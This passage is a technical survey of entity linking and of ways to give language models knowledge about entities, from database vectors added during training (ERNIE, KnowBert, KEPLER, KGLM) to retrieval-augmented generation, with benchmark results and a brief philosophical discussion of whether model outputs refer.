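GENRE, from about the same time, does without a shortlist. It is a language model that writes out the title of the entry, so that "Jordan plays for Chicago" leads to "Michael Jordan". Its multilingual successor, mGENRE, restricts the output to real Wikipedia titles, as Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) explain in *Think Before You Link*. At each step, only tokens that continue an existing title are allowed: after "Michael", the model can write "Jordan" or "Jackson" but not "Chicago" unless some title begins that way. This prevents invented titles but not wrong ones. (Other developers have built linkers into the language model itself.)

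In most recent designs, a general-purpose language model does the last step by answering a multiple-choice question. In the system that Polat and colleagues tested, a search program first finds 16 candidates. The model then receives the text with the mention marked, along with a short description of each candidate, and answers with a candidate's number or "None of the candidates". The model needs no special training for this.

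*LELA* (2026) has the model reason in writing before it chooses an entry, repeats this several times, and takes the majority answer. Reasoning can also cause errors. In one of the paper's examples, the model considered the wrong mention and so picked a wrong entry. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, studied this question for models with up to 4 billion parameters. On familiar kinds of text, reasoning made almost no difference. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge each candidate separately, without reasoning, and it averaged 81.0 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for LELA with a 26-billion-parameter model. Reasoning helped a great deal when the subject matter was new to the linker, and also on names chosen so that the prior points to the wrong entity.

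Another way to limit computation is to use a language model only for difficult mentions. The system built by Li, Galimov and colleagues leaves easy cases like "NPR news in Washington" to ReFinED, a fast conventional linker. It sends harder ones like "Target fell 1.52 or 3 percent to 48.77" to a language model, which can infer from the nearby names Saks and Home Depot that the text is about a retailer's shares. This cut the text the language model had to process by 48 to 65 percent. With the best choice of language model for each test, accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points lower than when a language model handled every mention. The system was more accurate than ReFinED alone on five of six tests, by up to 4.5 points, but less accurate on Wikipedia articles, which ReFinED had been trained on.

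### How often linkers are right

ZELDA, a common benchmark, combines nine test sets from news, web pages, Wikipedia and social media. One of them consists of *overshadowed* names, where the right entity is less prominent than another with the same or a similar name. Polat and colleagues compared VERBALIZED, a recent linker with paired encoders, with two systems in which GPT-5.4-mini makes the final choice. The scores are F1, which here is roughly the percentage of mentions linked correctly:

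| Search for candidates | Final choice | Average of nine sets | Overshadowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERBALIZED | VERBALIZED | 82.3 | 66.3 |
| BM25 | GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3 | 74.8 |
| VERBALIZED | GPT-5.4-mini | 88.5 | 83.8 |

A language model is clearly better than the encoders at making the final choice, and the gain is largest where the prior favors the wrong entry. But it cannot choose an entry that the search missed. For overshadowed names, BM25 included the right entry among its 16 candidates only 84 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for VERBALIZED.

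Haffoudhi and colleagues report much lower accuracy for overshadowed names, about 41 to 51 percent for most of the systems they compared. They used ZELDA's candidate lists, which were built from priors and may often leave out the less famous entity. That would explain why VERBALIZED, which searches all entries, did better even without a language model.

Averages also hide how badly linkers do on rare entities. Pengpun and colleagues tested a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, which could search English Wikipedia, on linking mentions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese texts, each with a picture. It got 87.9 percent right overall, but only 57.5 percent for the 5 percent of entities with the fewest page views and 63.9 percent for the 5 percent with articles in the fewest languages. These groups overlap less than one might expect, since an entity can be famous in one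 country and barely documented elsewhere. The error rate was 31.1 percent for entities in the bottom 5 percent on at least one of 15 such measures, and 8.4 percent for the rest.

Without search, reasoning made no significant difference on the rare groups. Search improved the reasoning model's results by 3.8 points overall and by 18.8 points for entities with few language editions. In 72 percent of the remaining errors, the search never returned the right entry. One cause was an alias that the model misread. Japanese newspapers abbreviate "the United States" to the single character 米, but the model treated it as a surname and never searched for the country. Some of the errors were valid variants of the right title, which were counted as wrong because the test required the exact title of the English article.

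Names in old documents are even harder to match. In *It's All About the Confidence*, Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026) compared linkers on 19th- and 20th-century newspapers, music periodicals and commentaries on Greek classics, in six languages. The best F1 scores for each kind of text and language ranged from 0.50, for English commentaries, to 0.72, for English newspapers. Scanning errors garble names, and the commentaries refer to many literary works, which linkers handle poorly. For example, a mention of the hero Odysseus can be linked to the *Odyssey*. The language models were fairly small, with 8 to 27 billion parameters in the researchers' own system, so larger ones might do better.

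### People without an entry

*Lost and Found* (Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) points out that most leading linkers are designed as if every mention had an entry, and the usual benchmarks rarely test mentions without one. In the historical newspapers Santini and colleagues used, 26 percent of mentions in one collection and 43 percent in another had no Wikidata entry. Wikidata and the web both tend to leave out certain groups, including women in historical records, so the people a linker cannot find are often those a language model has the least information about.

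There are three common ways to detect a missing entry. The oldest is to reject the best candidate if its score falls below a threshold, and the others are to train a separate classifier or to ask a language model. Santini and colleagues asked the model two questions, first whether any candidate matched exactly and then, if so, which one. On collections with many missing entries, this often worked better than a single question, since a model that has to do both at once tends to pick a candidate even when none matches. On the commentaries, where only 2.4 percent of mentions had no entry, the extra question made the results worse because the model rejected too many good candidates. Even with two questions, the system detected 52 percent of the missing entries in Finnish newspapers and 18 percent in Swedish ones, where it used a different model.

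Polat and colleagues tested a slightly different case, in which the entry exists but the search fails to find it. BM25 missed the entry for 9.6 percent of mentions. GPT-5.4-mini answered "None of the candidates" in 45 percent of these cases, and when it gave that answer it was right 75 percent of the time. Counting correct refusals as successes raised its score from 86.3 to 90.7. The answer still doesn't show whether the person is missing from the database or only from the candidate list.

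Whether an entry exists also depends on the date. Santini and colleagues examined 100 of their system's apparent errors and found that 18 were correct answers. In many of these cases, the test's answer key marked the name as having no entry, but the system had found one, most likely because editors had added it after the key was written. Graciotti and colleagues try to speed up the adding of entries by having language models draft them for people who appear in 19th-century music periodicals but not in the database. The models were good at identifying a person's gender and family name but poor at finding the date of birth.

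### Does an identifier connect a name to the world?

The Wikidata identifier for the retailer Target, Q1046951, distinguishes the company from a British television series of the same name. But the identifier is also just a string of characters, and nothing in it connects it to an actual shop. One could therefore argue that linking a name to a database entry only replaces an ambiguous symbol with an unambiguous one.

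That objection follows from an argument by Bender and Koller (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. It argues that a system trained on form alone cannot learn this relation from any amount of text, because text contains only the forms. If this is right, adding identifiers or triples to the training data would not help, because they are also form.

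Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that words can refer to things even if the speaker knows almost nothing about them. In their example, a student named Luke reads a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved the result. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about the man fits Gödel. If ants traced the same sentence in the sand by chance, it would not be about anyone.

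Luke's beliefs cannot explain the difference, so Mandelkern and Linzen look to the history of the word. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back, from speaker to speaker, to Peano. This view, called *externalism*, holds that things outside a speaker's head determine what the speaker's words refer to. A model's training text has the same kind of history, since people used its words to refer to things, and that may be enough for the model's words to refer to the same things.

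The two papers disagree less than it seems. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words mean, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words refer, which they think doesn't require the model to know anything about the history linking a word to its referent. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument depends on whether a model belongs to a language community. They suspect that belonging requires at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They don't regard their argument as decisive because they leave open whether models can have that intention.

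Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a word's history cannot settle which of several meanings applies. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which she meant, even if her listeners reasonably take it the other way. They conclude that a model's sentence has no definite meaning, because they think that a model has no such intentions. The same argument would apply to a model's sentence "Jordan studies machine learning", since people use "Jordan" for the country, the athlete and the scientist.

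A defender of the externalist view could argue that the user's question fixes the reference. If someone asks about the Berkeley professor and the model answers with "Jordan", the question may already have settled who the name refers to, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to leave room for that. Sakata and colleagues' evidence that a model's vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the state separate once the context is clear shows some internal distinction, but critics can deny that it amounts to an intention. Externalists may not want this evidence either, since according to *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), what an expression is about depends on relations to the world and not on internal computation.

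Heinzerling and Inui, who count entity links as a form of grounding, take a more modest position. They agree with Bender and Koller that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, but favor models that predict an entity itself instead of a name that may not correspond to one. When they gave each of a million entities its own symbol in a model's vocabulary, the model memorised 97 percent of 5 million statements. However, this method became too slow for 6 million entities, and it needs text that already contains links. Models that used ordinary names could handle all 6 million, but often failed on long names that appeared in only a few statements.

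In practical terms, a link connects a sentence to a database record. A program can use the link to look up a birth date, or to recognise that two articles with different spellings are about the same person. This works whether or not the model's words refer to anything, as long as the link and the database are correct. Databases also have their own ambiguities. Wikidata, for example, has separate entries for the god Apollo and for Phoebus, another of his names, so a linker can choose a sensible entry that differs from the one in the answer key.

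Settling the philosophical dispute would not make the outputs more accurate. Luke's sentence, for example, refers to Peano but is false. Suppose a model writes that Michael I. Jordan, the computer scientist, won six championships with the Chicago Bulls. The sentence is a false statement about a real person if its words refer, but even if they don't, anyone who believes it is misinformed, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that people can learn from a model's outputs. The same holds when a model mixes up retrieved documents about two namesakes or merges several people into one biography. A correct link to the scientist's entry would at least show which record to check the championship claim against.

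## Adding entity databases to the model during training

An entity linker operates outside the language model, so its links can help the model only if they are fed into it. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried to do this during training, in response to the complaint that models trained on plain text have no links to entities. ERNIE places vectors from a database alongside the words. KnowBert and Entities as Experts build a linker and a store of entity vectors into the network. Pretrained Encyclopedia and KEPLER leave the network as it is and change the training task. KGLM copies facts from a small graph as it generates text. All but KGLM are fill-in-the-blank models like BERT.

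### Database vectors alongside the words

A neural network cannot read a triple directly, so the triple first has to become numbers. A common method, TransE, trains one vector for every entity and every relation, so that subject plus relation comes out close to object. It measures how badly a triple fits by the distance

d(h, r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖

where h, r and t are the vectors of the subject, relation and object. If Amman is (1, 2) and "capital of" is (2, −1), then Jordan should be near (3, 1). Training reduces the distance for triples in the database and increases it for altered ones, such as (Petra, capital of, Jordan).

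Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, trained entity vectors on 24 million Wikidata triples about 5 million entities. The upper six of ERNIE's 12 layers merge each entity's vector with the vector of the first token of its name. In the paper's example, the text says that Bob Dylan wrote "Blowin' in the Wind" and *Chronicles: Volume One*. Without the information that the first is a song and the second a book, a model can't infer from "wrote" that Dylan is both a songwriter and an author.

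ERNIE also adds a training task. The training program hides 15 percent of the links, and the model has to pick the right entity for each from those in the passage. In another 5 percent, the program replaces the entity with a random one so that the model learns to handle a linker's mistakes.

On FewRel, a test of naming the relation between two marked entities in a sentence, ERNIE reached an F1 score of 88.3, compared with 84.9 for BERT. Most of this gain disappeared if the researchers left out either the entity vectors (85.8) or the extra training task (85.6). But FewRel gives the model a sentence that states the relation, so it tests reading more than recall. (Baidu's model in *ERNIE* (2019) has the same name by coincidence. It learns by filling in whole phrases and names.)

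### KnowBert step by step

ERNIE depends on a separate linker, whereas KnowBert has its own and trains it together with the language model. Peters and colleagues inserted it between layers 10 and 11 of the smaller BERT, which has 12 layers. For "Jordan plays for Chicago", it works like this:

1. A fixed dictionary finds the *candidate mentions*, "Jordan" and "Chicago", and lists up to 30 entities for each, with their priors. The list also includes a "no entity" option.
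2. KnowBert combines the vectors of the tokens in each mention m into one *span vector*. The span vectors then attend to each other, so "Chicago" can influence how the model reads "Jordan". The result is sₘ.
3. A small network scores each candidate k from its prior pₘₖ and from how well its entity vector eₘₖ matches the span vector:

   ψₘₖ = MLP(pₘₖ, sₘ · eₘₖ)

4. KnowBert discards candidates that score below a threshold δ and turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1. This operation is called a *softmax*:

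   wₘₖ = exp(ψₘₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ψₘⱼ), summing over candidates with ψₘⱼ ≥ δ

5. The weights determine a mixture of the entity vectors, which KnowBert adds to the span vector:

   ẽₘ = Σₖ wₘₖ eₘₖ and s′ₘ = sₘ + ẽₘ

If no candidate reaches the threshold, a special "no entity" vector replaces ẽₘ.
6. In *word-to-entity attention*, every token in the passage attends to all the enriched span vectors. KnowBert adds the result to the token's vector and passes the sum to layer 11.

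Suppose the scores for "Jordan" are 3 for the athlete, 1 for the country and −1 for the scientist, and the threshold is 0. KnowBert discards the scientist, whose score is below the threshold. The athlete gets a weight of e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88 and the country gets 0.12, so KnowBert adds a vector that is mostly the athlete's, without having to choose one entity as a conventional linker does.

Training minimises a joint loss, L = L_BERT + L_EL. The first part is BERT's usual loss, mainly for predicting hidden tokens. The second applies only to text with labelled links. For the Wikipedia entities it is

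L_EL = max(0, γ − ψ_correct) + Σ max(0, γ + ψ_wrong)

This loss reaches zero once the correct entity scores at least γ and every wrong one scores at most −γ. With γ = 1, the scores above give a loss of 2, all of it from the country. Only about a fifth of the training batches had labelled links. Training did not change the entity vectors. The training program hid the candidates for any name that contained a hidden token, because those candidates would have revealed the answer.

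### What KnowBert gained

Peters and colleagues measured how well KnowBert predicts hidden tokens by its *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token. In the earlier example about Amman, three tokens had a total loss of 2.30, so the average is 0.77 and the perplexity is e^0.77 = 2.15. This is about the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. They also used the mean reciprocal rank from their fact test described earlier, where higher is better.

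| Model | Perplexity | Mean reciprocal rank on Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 5.5 | 0.09 |
| BERT, larger version | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| KnowBert with Wikipedia entities | 4.3 | 0.26 |
| KnowBert with WordNet | 4.1 | 0.22 |
| KnowBert with both | 3.5 | 0.31 |

Surprisingly, adding WordNet more than doubled the smaller BERT's score on facts such as who founded Adidas, although WordNet is a database of English words and their senses and doesn't help answer such questions. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from the added layers or the additional training rather than from knowledge about the entities. The Wikipedia version used no triples. Its 470,000 entity vectors came from Wikipedia text, and vectors based on Wikidata relations did not improve results in early experiments.

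The gains also varied by relation. The version with both databases scored 0.48 for a person's father, compared with 0.14 for the larger BERT, but only 0.10 for a film's director, compared with 0.04. KnowBert took less than half as long as the larger BERT to process the same text. Its built-in linker scored about 74 on a standard test, well below the 82.6 of a specialised linker.

### A memory slot for each entity

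*Entities as Experts* (Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues, 2020) kept the links but not the database vectors. Its model has a memory with one vector for each of a million Wikipedia entities, and learns these vectors from text along with its other weights. After the fourth of 12 layers, the model detects the names in the passage and forms a vector from the first and last token of each. For each name, it then retrieves the 100 most similar entity vectors and adds a weighted mixture of them. During training, the model had to fill in hidden names. Wikipedia's hyperlinks identified the correct entity vector, but only 12 percent of mentions were linked.

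Févry and colleagues also trained a version with the same memory but without the links. It correctly predicted 46.9 percent of the tokens in hidden names, compared with 56.9 percent for the version with links. For a model of this size, this fairly direct test supports the 2019 claim that models recall facts poorly because their training data lack links.

Database content helped much less. The researchers tried several starting points for the entity vectors and either froze them or trained them further. The scores are percentages of correct answers to quiz questions from a test called TriviaQA, in a smaller setup with 200,000 entities:

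| Starting vectors | Numbers per vector | Frozen | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | – | 30.9 |
| TransE, from Wikidata triples | 100 | 24.2 | 30.6 |
| Random | 300 | – | 33.2 |
| From Wikipedia text, as in KnowBert | 300 | 30.1 | 33.9 |

Frozen Wikidata vectors did clearly worse than vectors the model learned from scratch, and when trained further, they did no better than vectors that started out random. The model benefited from having a separate place for each entity and links that indicated when to use it.

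However, a linking error in such a memory can lead to a wrong answer. When asked which early aviator flew a plane called Jason, the model linked "Jason" to the Greek hero and answered "Icarus" instead of Amy Johnson. It also did much worse on answers that appeared fewer than 100 times in its training text, and it has no slot for an entity outside its list.

### A different training task

Xiong, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Pretrained Encyclopedia*, used links only to prepare the training data. They replaced names in Wikipedia articles with names of other entities of the same type, and trained a BERT-type model to detect the replacements. For example, "Jordan plays for the Chicago Bulls" might become "Jordan plays for the Boston Celtics". Both sentences are grammatical and name a basketball team, so detecting the replacement requires some information about Jordan.

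The model gives each name a probability P of being the original. The loss is −ln P for an original name and −ln(1 − P) for a replacement. If the model gives both teams a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for the Bulls and 2.30 for the Celtics. The researchers made ten copies of each passage with different replacements, and never replaced two neighbouring names, because replacing both could produce a true statement. The model also continued to predict hidden tokens outside the names.

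Xiong and colleagues tested recall on 10,000 facts of ten kinds, mostly about well-known entities. For each fact, the models ranked between 190 and 906 possible answers. The new model placed a right answer in its top ten 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for the larger BERT and 16.3 percent for GPT-2. It did far better on capitals (49.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the larger BERT) but worse on places of birth and death. The comparison favors the new model somewhat because it was trained to judge whether a name fits a sentence, which is almost what the test requires. But it beat BERT on four sets of questions that came with retrieved text, by an average of 2.7 F1 points, and it needs no linker after training.

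In *KEPLER*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained one network on text and triples together. They started from RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook had trained on much more data. KEPLER computes an entity's vector from the opening of its Wikipedia article. One part of the loss uses the TransE distance to make these vectors fit 20 million Wikidata triples, and the other is the usual loss for predicting hidden tokens. Since the vectors come from descriptions, KEPLER can produce one for an entity that was not in its training data.

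KEPLER classified relations better than RoBERTa but recalled facts about equally well. On the Wikidata part of LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test by Petroni and colleagues, it ranked the right word first for 24.6 percent of facts, compared with 24.7 percent for the original RoBERTa and 23.2 percent for a RoBERTa trained further on the same text as KEPLER. A model can therefore learn to represent entity descriptions in a way that fits 20 million triples without getting much better at completing sentences that state those triples.

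### Copying facts from a graph

The knowledge graph language model, or KGLM, keeps facts outside the weights and writes from left to right. *Barack's Wife Hillary* describes how it maintains a *local graph*, which contains the entities mentioned so far and their Wikidata facts. Before each token, it decides whether to write an ordinary word, mention a new entity or use a fact from the local graph. After "Super Mario Land is a platform game published by", it can:

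1. choose to use a fact from the graph;
2. select Super Mario Land as the subject and "publisher" as the relation;
3. follow that relation to Nintendo and copy a word from one of its aliases;
4. add Nintendo's own facts to the graph.

KGLM was trained on only 600 articles, but it predicted the correct first token for 29 percent of incomplete factual statements, about twice GPT-2's average. When given the correct database entry for the subject, it scored 39 percent. With automatic linking, KGLM did very well on people's birthplaces (85 percent, compared with 14 for GPT-2) but badly on which state a city is in (4 percent, compared with 62). The knowledge graph contained the facts about states, but KGLM often selected the wrong relation.

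Its facts are also easier to correct than those in any of the designs that turn facts into vectors or weights. When the researchers changed Barack Obama's birth date in the graph from August 4, 1961 to March 21, 2013, the model's top three predictions went from "August", "4" and "1961" to "March", "21" and "2013".

The drawback is that KGLM needs training text in which every mention is tied to an entity and, where possible, to a fact that explains it. To calculate the probability of unannotated text, it would also have to add up the probabilities of every possible set of annotations. There are far too many, so the researchers estimated the total from a sample.

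### Why large models did without it

These designs did not spread to the large general-purpose models that followed. Researchers documented several weaknesses in the designs, but it is unclear how much each one influenced the developers of large models.

The best-documented weakness is that better pre-training made the gains shrink. Wang and colleagues rebuilt ERNIE and KnowBert on top of RoBERTa and compared F1 scores on TACRED, another test of classifying relations:

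| Starting model | Alone | With ERNIE's additions | With KnowBert's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.0 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| RoBERTa | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped more than either database. On medical text, for which the linkers and entity vectors were not designed, the additions made RoBERTa less accurate in all 16 comparisons. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival design and did the rebuilding themselves, so someone else might have got more out of ERNIE and KnowBert. But the results of Févry and colleagues also show the benefits of larger models and suitable training. Their entity-memory model, with 367 million parameters, answered 53.4 percent of a set of TriviaQA questions, slightly more than T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters (50.1 percent). After additional training on filling in likely answers from Wikipedia, mostly names, T5 reached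 61.6 percent. Entity memory used parameters more efficiently, but a developer who could afford a much larger model didn't need it.

Frozen vectors and linking errors are also documented problems. Wang and colleagues add that entity vectors learned by a separate method are hard to align with a language model's own vectors, and that linking takes time. In their test, ERNIE took 780 seconds just to link the entities in TACRED's training sentences, more than the 508 seconds KEPLER needed to train on them.

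Models that store a vector for each entity cover a limited number of entities and are hard to update. ERNIE had vectors for 5 million entities, Entities as Experts for 1 million and KnowBert for about half a million, which leaves out most people and companies. A new entity needs a new vector, and a changed fact usually means training the vectors again. KEPLER doesn't need a stored vector for each entity, but changed facts are still a problem because the facts it has learned are in its weights.

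The cost of annotation is a plausible reason, but a weaker one than it seems, because a large developer can afford it. Kandpal and colleagues linked the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text in about three weeks on one machine. Assuming four bytes per token, Olmo 3's training mix is about 11 times as large, so the same software would need eight months on one machine or about a week on 34. Link quality may have been more of an obstacle, since Wikipedia's human-made links cover only a tiny part of a web corpus and software would have to predict the rest.

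The move from filling blanks to generating text probably also mattered. KnowBert's linker can use "Chicago" to identify "Jordan" because it has the whole sentence. A model that writes from left to right has to choose an entity before it has written the words that would identify it. Peters and colleagues wrote that their method would also work in such models, but they tested it only in BERT. KGLM was designed for generation, and its need for annotated text shows how much harder the problem becomes. Developers could also give retrieved documents to a finished model without any of this training, which may have been the deciding factor.

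### Graph vectors for a finished model

*ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) returns to entity vectors but leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a small network to compress an entity's Wikidata facts into 1 to 20 vectors. For Albert Einstein, the network takes up to 100 neighbouring entries, such as "walrus moustache", with their relations. It uses attention to combine them into a few vectors, which ConceptFormer inserts after Einstein's name as if they were extra tokens.

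The researchers used the smallest GPT-2, with about 0.1 billion parameters, and kept its weights frozen. Only ConceptFormer learned, from sentences cut off just before a fact, such as "Dr. Albert Einstein wore a bushy". They compared it with writing the same Wikidata facts into the prompt as text. The table gives results on Wikipedia sentences, in percent. An answer counts as found if each of its tokens is among the model's ten most probable at that point:

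| Model | No added facts | Facts as text | 15 ConceptFormer vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 19.5 | 32.4 | 72.5 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 51.8 | 78.3 | – |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 73.0 | 90.6 | – |

With 15 vectors, the smallest GPT-2 nearly matched an unaided Llama 2 more than 50 times its size. A single vector was enough to reach 61.1 percent, while the text version used 130 tokens on average. The subjects of the test sentences had not been subjects in training, so ConceptFormer can handle new entities, and a database change requires only new vectors.

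The comparison with text is less impressive than it looks, because ConceptFormer had trained on sentences like those in the test and the unaided GPT-2 had not. On artificial sentences, text did slightly better than 15 vectors (41.3 percent, compared with 38.2). The test data also identified each entity in advance, which removed the linking errors of the earlier designs. Above all, the smallest GPT-2 is poor at using facts in its prompt, and larger models are much better at it. Barmettler and colleagues expect their method to work with larger models but did not test any, so it is unknown whether the vectors would help a current model more than the same facts in plain text would.

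## Retrieving documents at answer time

ConceptFormer needs a specially trained network to turn facts into vectors, whereas anyone can paste the same facts into a prompt as text. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) automates this by fetching documents for a question and giving them to the model before it answers. The facts stay outside the weights, where an editor can correct them, and the answer can cite the page it came from, which is evidence grounding. But most retrieval systems search plain text rather than entity links, so an ambiguous name like "Jordan" can cause errors both when the system searches and when the model reads the results.

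### From question to answer

A basic system works in five steps:

1. *Index.* Before any question arrives, a program cuts a collection of documents into passages, often of about 100 words, and stores each in a searchable form.
2. *Query.* The system uses the question as a search query, sometimes after rewording it.
3. *Ranking.* A search program, the *retriever*, scores the passages against the query and returns the best few.
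4. *Reading.* The system puts these passages and the question into one prompt.
5. *Answering.* The model writes its answer, ideally naming the passages it used.

The retriever can rank passages by the words they share with the query or by the similarity of vectors. BM25, the standard keyword formula, does the former. In simplified form it is

score(q, d) = Σ_w idf(w) · tf(w, d), where idf(w) ≈ ln(N / n_w)

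The sum covers the words w that the query q and the passage d have in common. N is the number of passages, and n_w is the number that contain w. The factor tf grows with the number of times w occurs in the passage, though less with each repetition, and is lower for long passages. In a collection of 21 million passages, a surname that occurs in ten of them gets a weight of 14.6, while "born", if it occurs in a million, gets 3.0. A rare name therefore dominates the score. But BM25 does not match "a native of Oslo" in a passage to "born" in a query.

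*Dense retrievers* can make that connection. They work like the entity linker BLINK, with one encoder for questions and one for passages. For each training question there is one right passage p⁺ and several wrong ones pⱼ⁻, and training lowers the loss

L = −ln [ exp f(q, p⁺) / (exp f(q, p⁺) + Σⱼ exp f(q, pⱼ⁻)) ]

where f is the dot product of the two vectors. This pulls a question towards its right passage and away from the others. It works less well for a name the encoders have hardly ever seen, because nothing has taught them to give that name a vector of its own.

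### Two Jordans in one formula

The original RAG model calculates the probability of an answer y to a question x from every retrieved passage z:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

The first factor is the probability the retriever gives to the passage, a softmax of its search scores. The second is the probability that the model gives the answer after reading that passage. Suppose someone asks "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" and the retriever finds two passages. One is about the athlete, who went to the University of North Carolina, and the other is about the computer scientist, who took his doctorate in San Diego. With invented numbers:

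| | Passage on the athlete | Passage on the scientist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search score | 3 | 2 | |
| Probability of the passage | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| "North Carolina" after reading it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.10 = 0.68 |
| "San Diego" after reading it | 0 | 0.80 | 0.27 × 0.80 = 0.22 |

The 0.10 allows for the chance that a model may produce the athlete's university from its training data even when given the passage about the scientist. The system answers "North Carolina". If the question mentions machine learning, the search scores might change to 1 and 4. The scientist's passage then has a probability of 0.95, and the system answers "San Diego", which has a probability of 0.76 compared with 0.14 for "North Carolina".

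The formula has no term for which person a passage describes. It adds up support for each answer as though all the passages were about the same Jordan, so a third passage about the athlete would further strengthen "North Carolina". The best response to the original question would name both men, but under this formula the model reads one passage at a time, and neither passage alone supports that response. Most later systems put all the passages into one prompt, so the model can compare them but can also mix them up.

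### REALM, RAG and RETRO

The three best-known early designs differ in when the model first receives retrieved text. In 2020, Guu, Lee and colleagues at Google introduced *REALM*, which used retrieval during pre-training. The model had to fill in hidden words in a sentence, often names and dates, after fetching passages from Wikipedia. Training also adjusted the retriever to give higher scores to passages that made the hidden word more probable. These adjustments made the stored passage vectors outdated, so the training program had to keep rebuilding the index. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, REALM answered about 40 percent correctly, compared with 34.5 percent for a closed-book T5 more than 30 times its size.

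Lewis, Perez and colleagues at Facebook published the model that gave RAG its name later that year. They took a generator and a retriever that were already trained and trained them together only on the final task, keeping the passage index fixed. They also showed that swapping the index could update the model's answers without further training. They asked the model who held 82 political offices, using either a 2016 or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the index. When the copy matched the year of the office-holders, the model was right about 70 percent of the time. With the wrong copy, it was right 12 percent of the time for 2016 leaders and 4 percent for 2018 leaders.

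*RETRO*, from Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), returned to retrieval during pre-training, but with a fixed retriever and a database of 2 trillion tokens. For every 64 tokens of text, the model fetched similar passages from the database and attended to them through extra layers. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 while using 25 times fewer parameters.

Today's usual arrangement is simpler than any of these, since developers mostly connect a finished model to a search engine. (Some researchers still pre-train models to rely on supplied context.)

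### Models that run their own searches

A fixed pipeline searches once, using the user's wording. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early alternative, was a version of GPT-3 trained to operate a text-only browser by imitating people who searched, opened pages and copied out quotations. Current chatbots search in a similar way, which developers call *agentic* search. The model writes a query and receives a list of titles and snippets. It opens the pages that look useful, checks whether they answer the question, and writes another query if they don't. It can repeat this many times before answering.

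Later rounds of search matter most for entities. If a search for "Michael Jordan education" returns only pages about basketball, a model looking for the scientist can add "Berkeley" and search again. It can also look up an unfamiliar name from one page in the next search. But the model has to detect that the results are about the wrong person, and its searches can still miss the right page, as searches often did in the linking experiments by Pengpun and colleagues.

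Testing a model's ability to retrieve documents requires questions it can't answer from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) generates deliberately difficult questions from recent news articles and renews them regularly, because some model's training data will eventually cover any fixed set of questions.

### Rare and popular entities

Kandpal and colleagues had shown that models answer questions less accurately when their training data contains fewer relevant documents. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) examined when retrieval makes up for this. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples of 16 kinds, and measured the popularity of each question's subject by its Wikipedia page views. Retrieval helped a great deal with obscure subjects. It could do harm with popular ones, because the retrieved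 passage could mislead a model that would often have answered correctly without it.

For the strongest GPT-3 model at the time, retrieval turned 17 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 10 percent from right to wrong. When a right answer became wrong, the top passage contained the answer only 14 percent of the time. The researchers therefore had the system retrieve only for subjects below a certain popularity, which worked better than retrieving for every question.

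Later evidence has strengthened the first half of the finding. Studies described below found that web search cut one model's error rate on specialised research questions from 84 to 30 percent, and that without search, chatbots scored 31 to 46 percentage points lower on questions about the day's news.

Retrieval probably does less harm now on questions about well-known subjects. The harm came mostly from poor passages, and retrievers now find much better ones for these subjects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often the answer appears in the top ten passages on PopQA. For frequent entities, the rate was 54 percent with BM25, 80 percent with Contriever (which Mallen and colleagues used), and 90 percent with the newer NV-Embed. Retrieval should also do less harm when a model can reject a useless page and search again. But none of these studies repeated the comparison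 with a current model on questions sorted by popularity, so some smaller harm may persist.

### When the retriever misses the right page

Retrievers also do worse on rare entities, where they are supposed to help models. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) showed this with EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from Wikidata, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They compared BM25 with DPR, a dense retriever that clearly beat BM25 on Natural Questions. On EntityQuestions, DPR's top 20 passages included one with the answer for only about half the questions, compared with roughly 72 percent for BM25. DPR could handle common entities, but it could handle rare ones only if it had been trained on questions of the same form.

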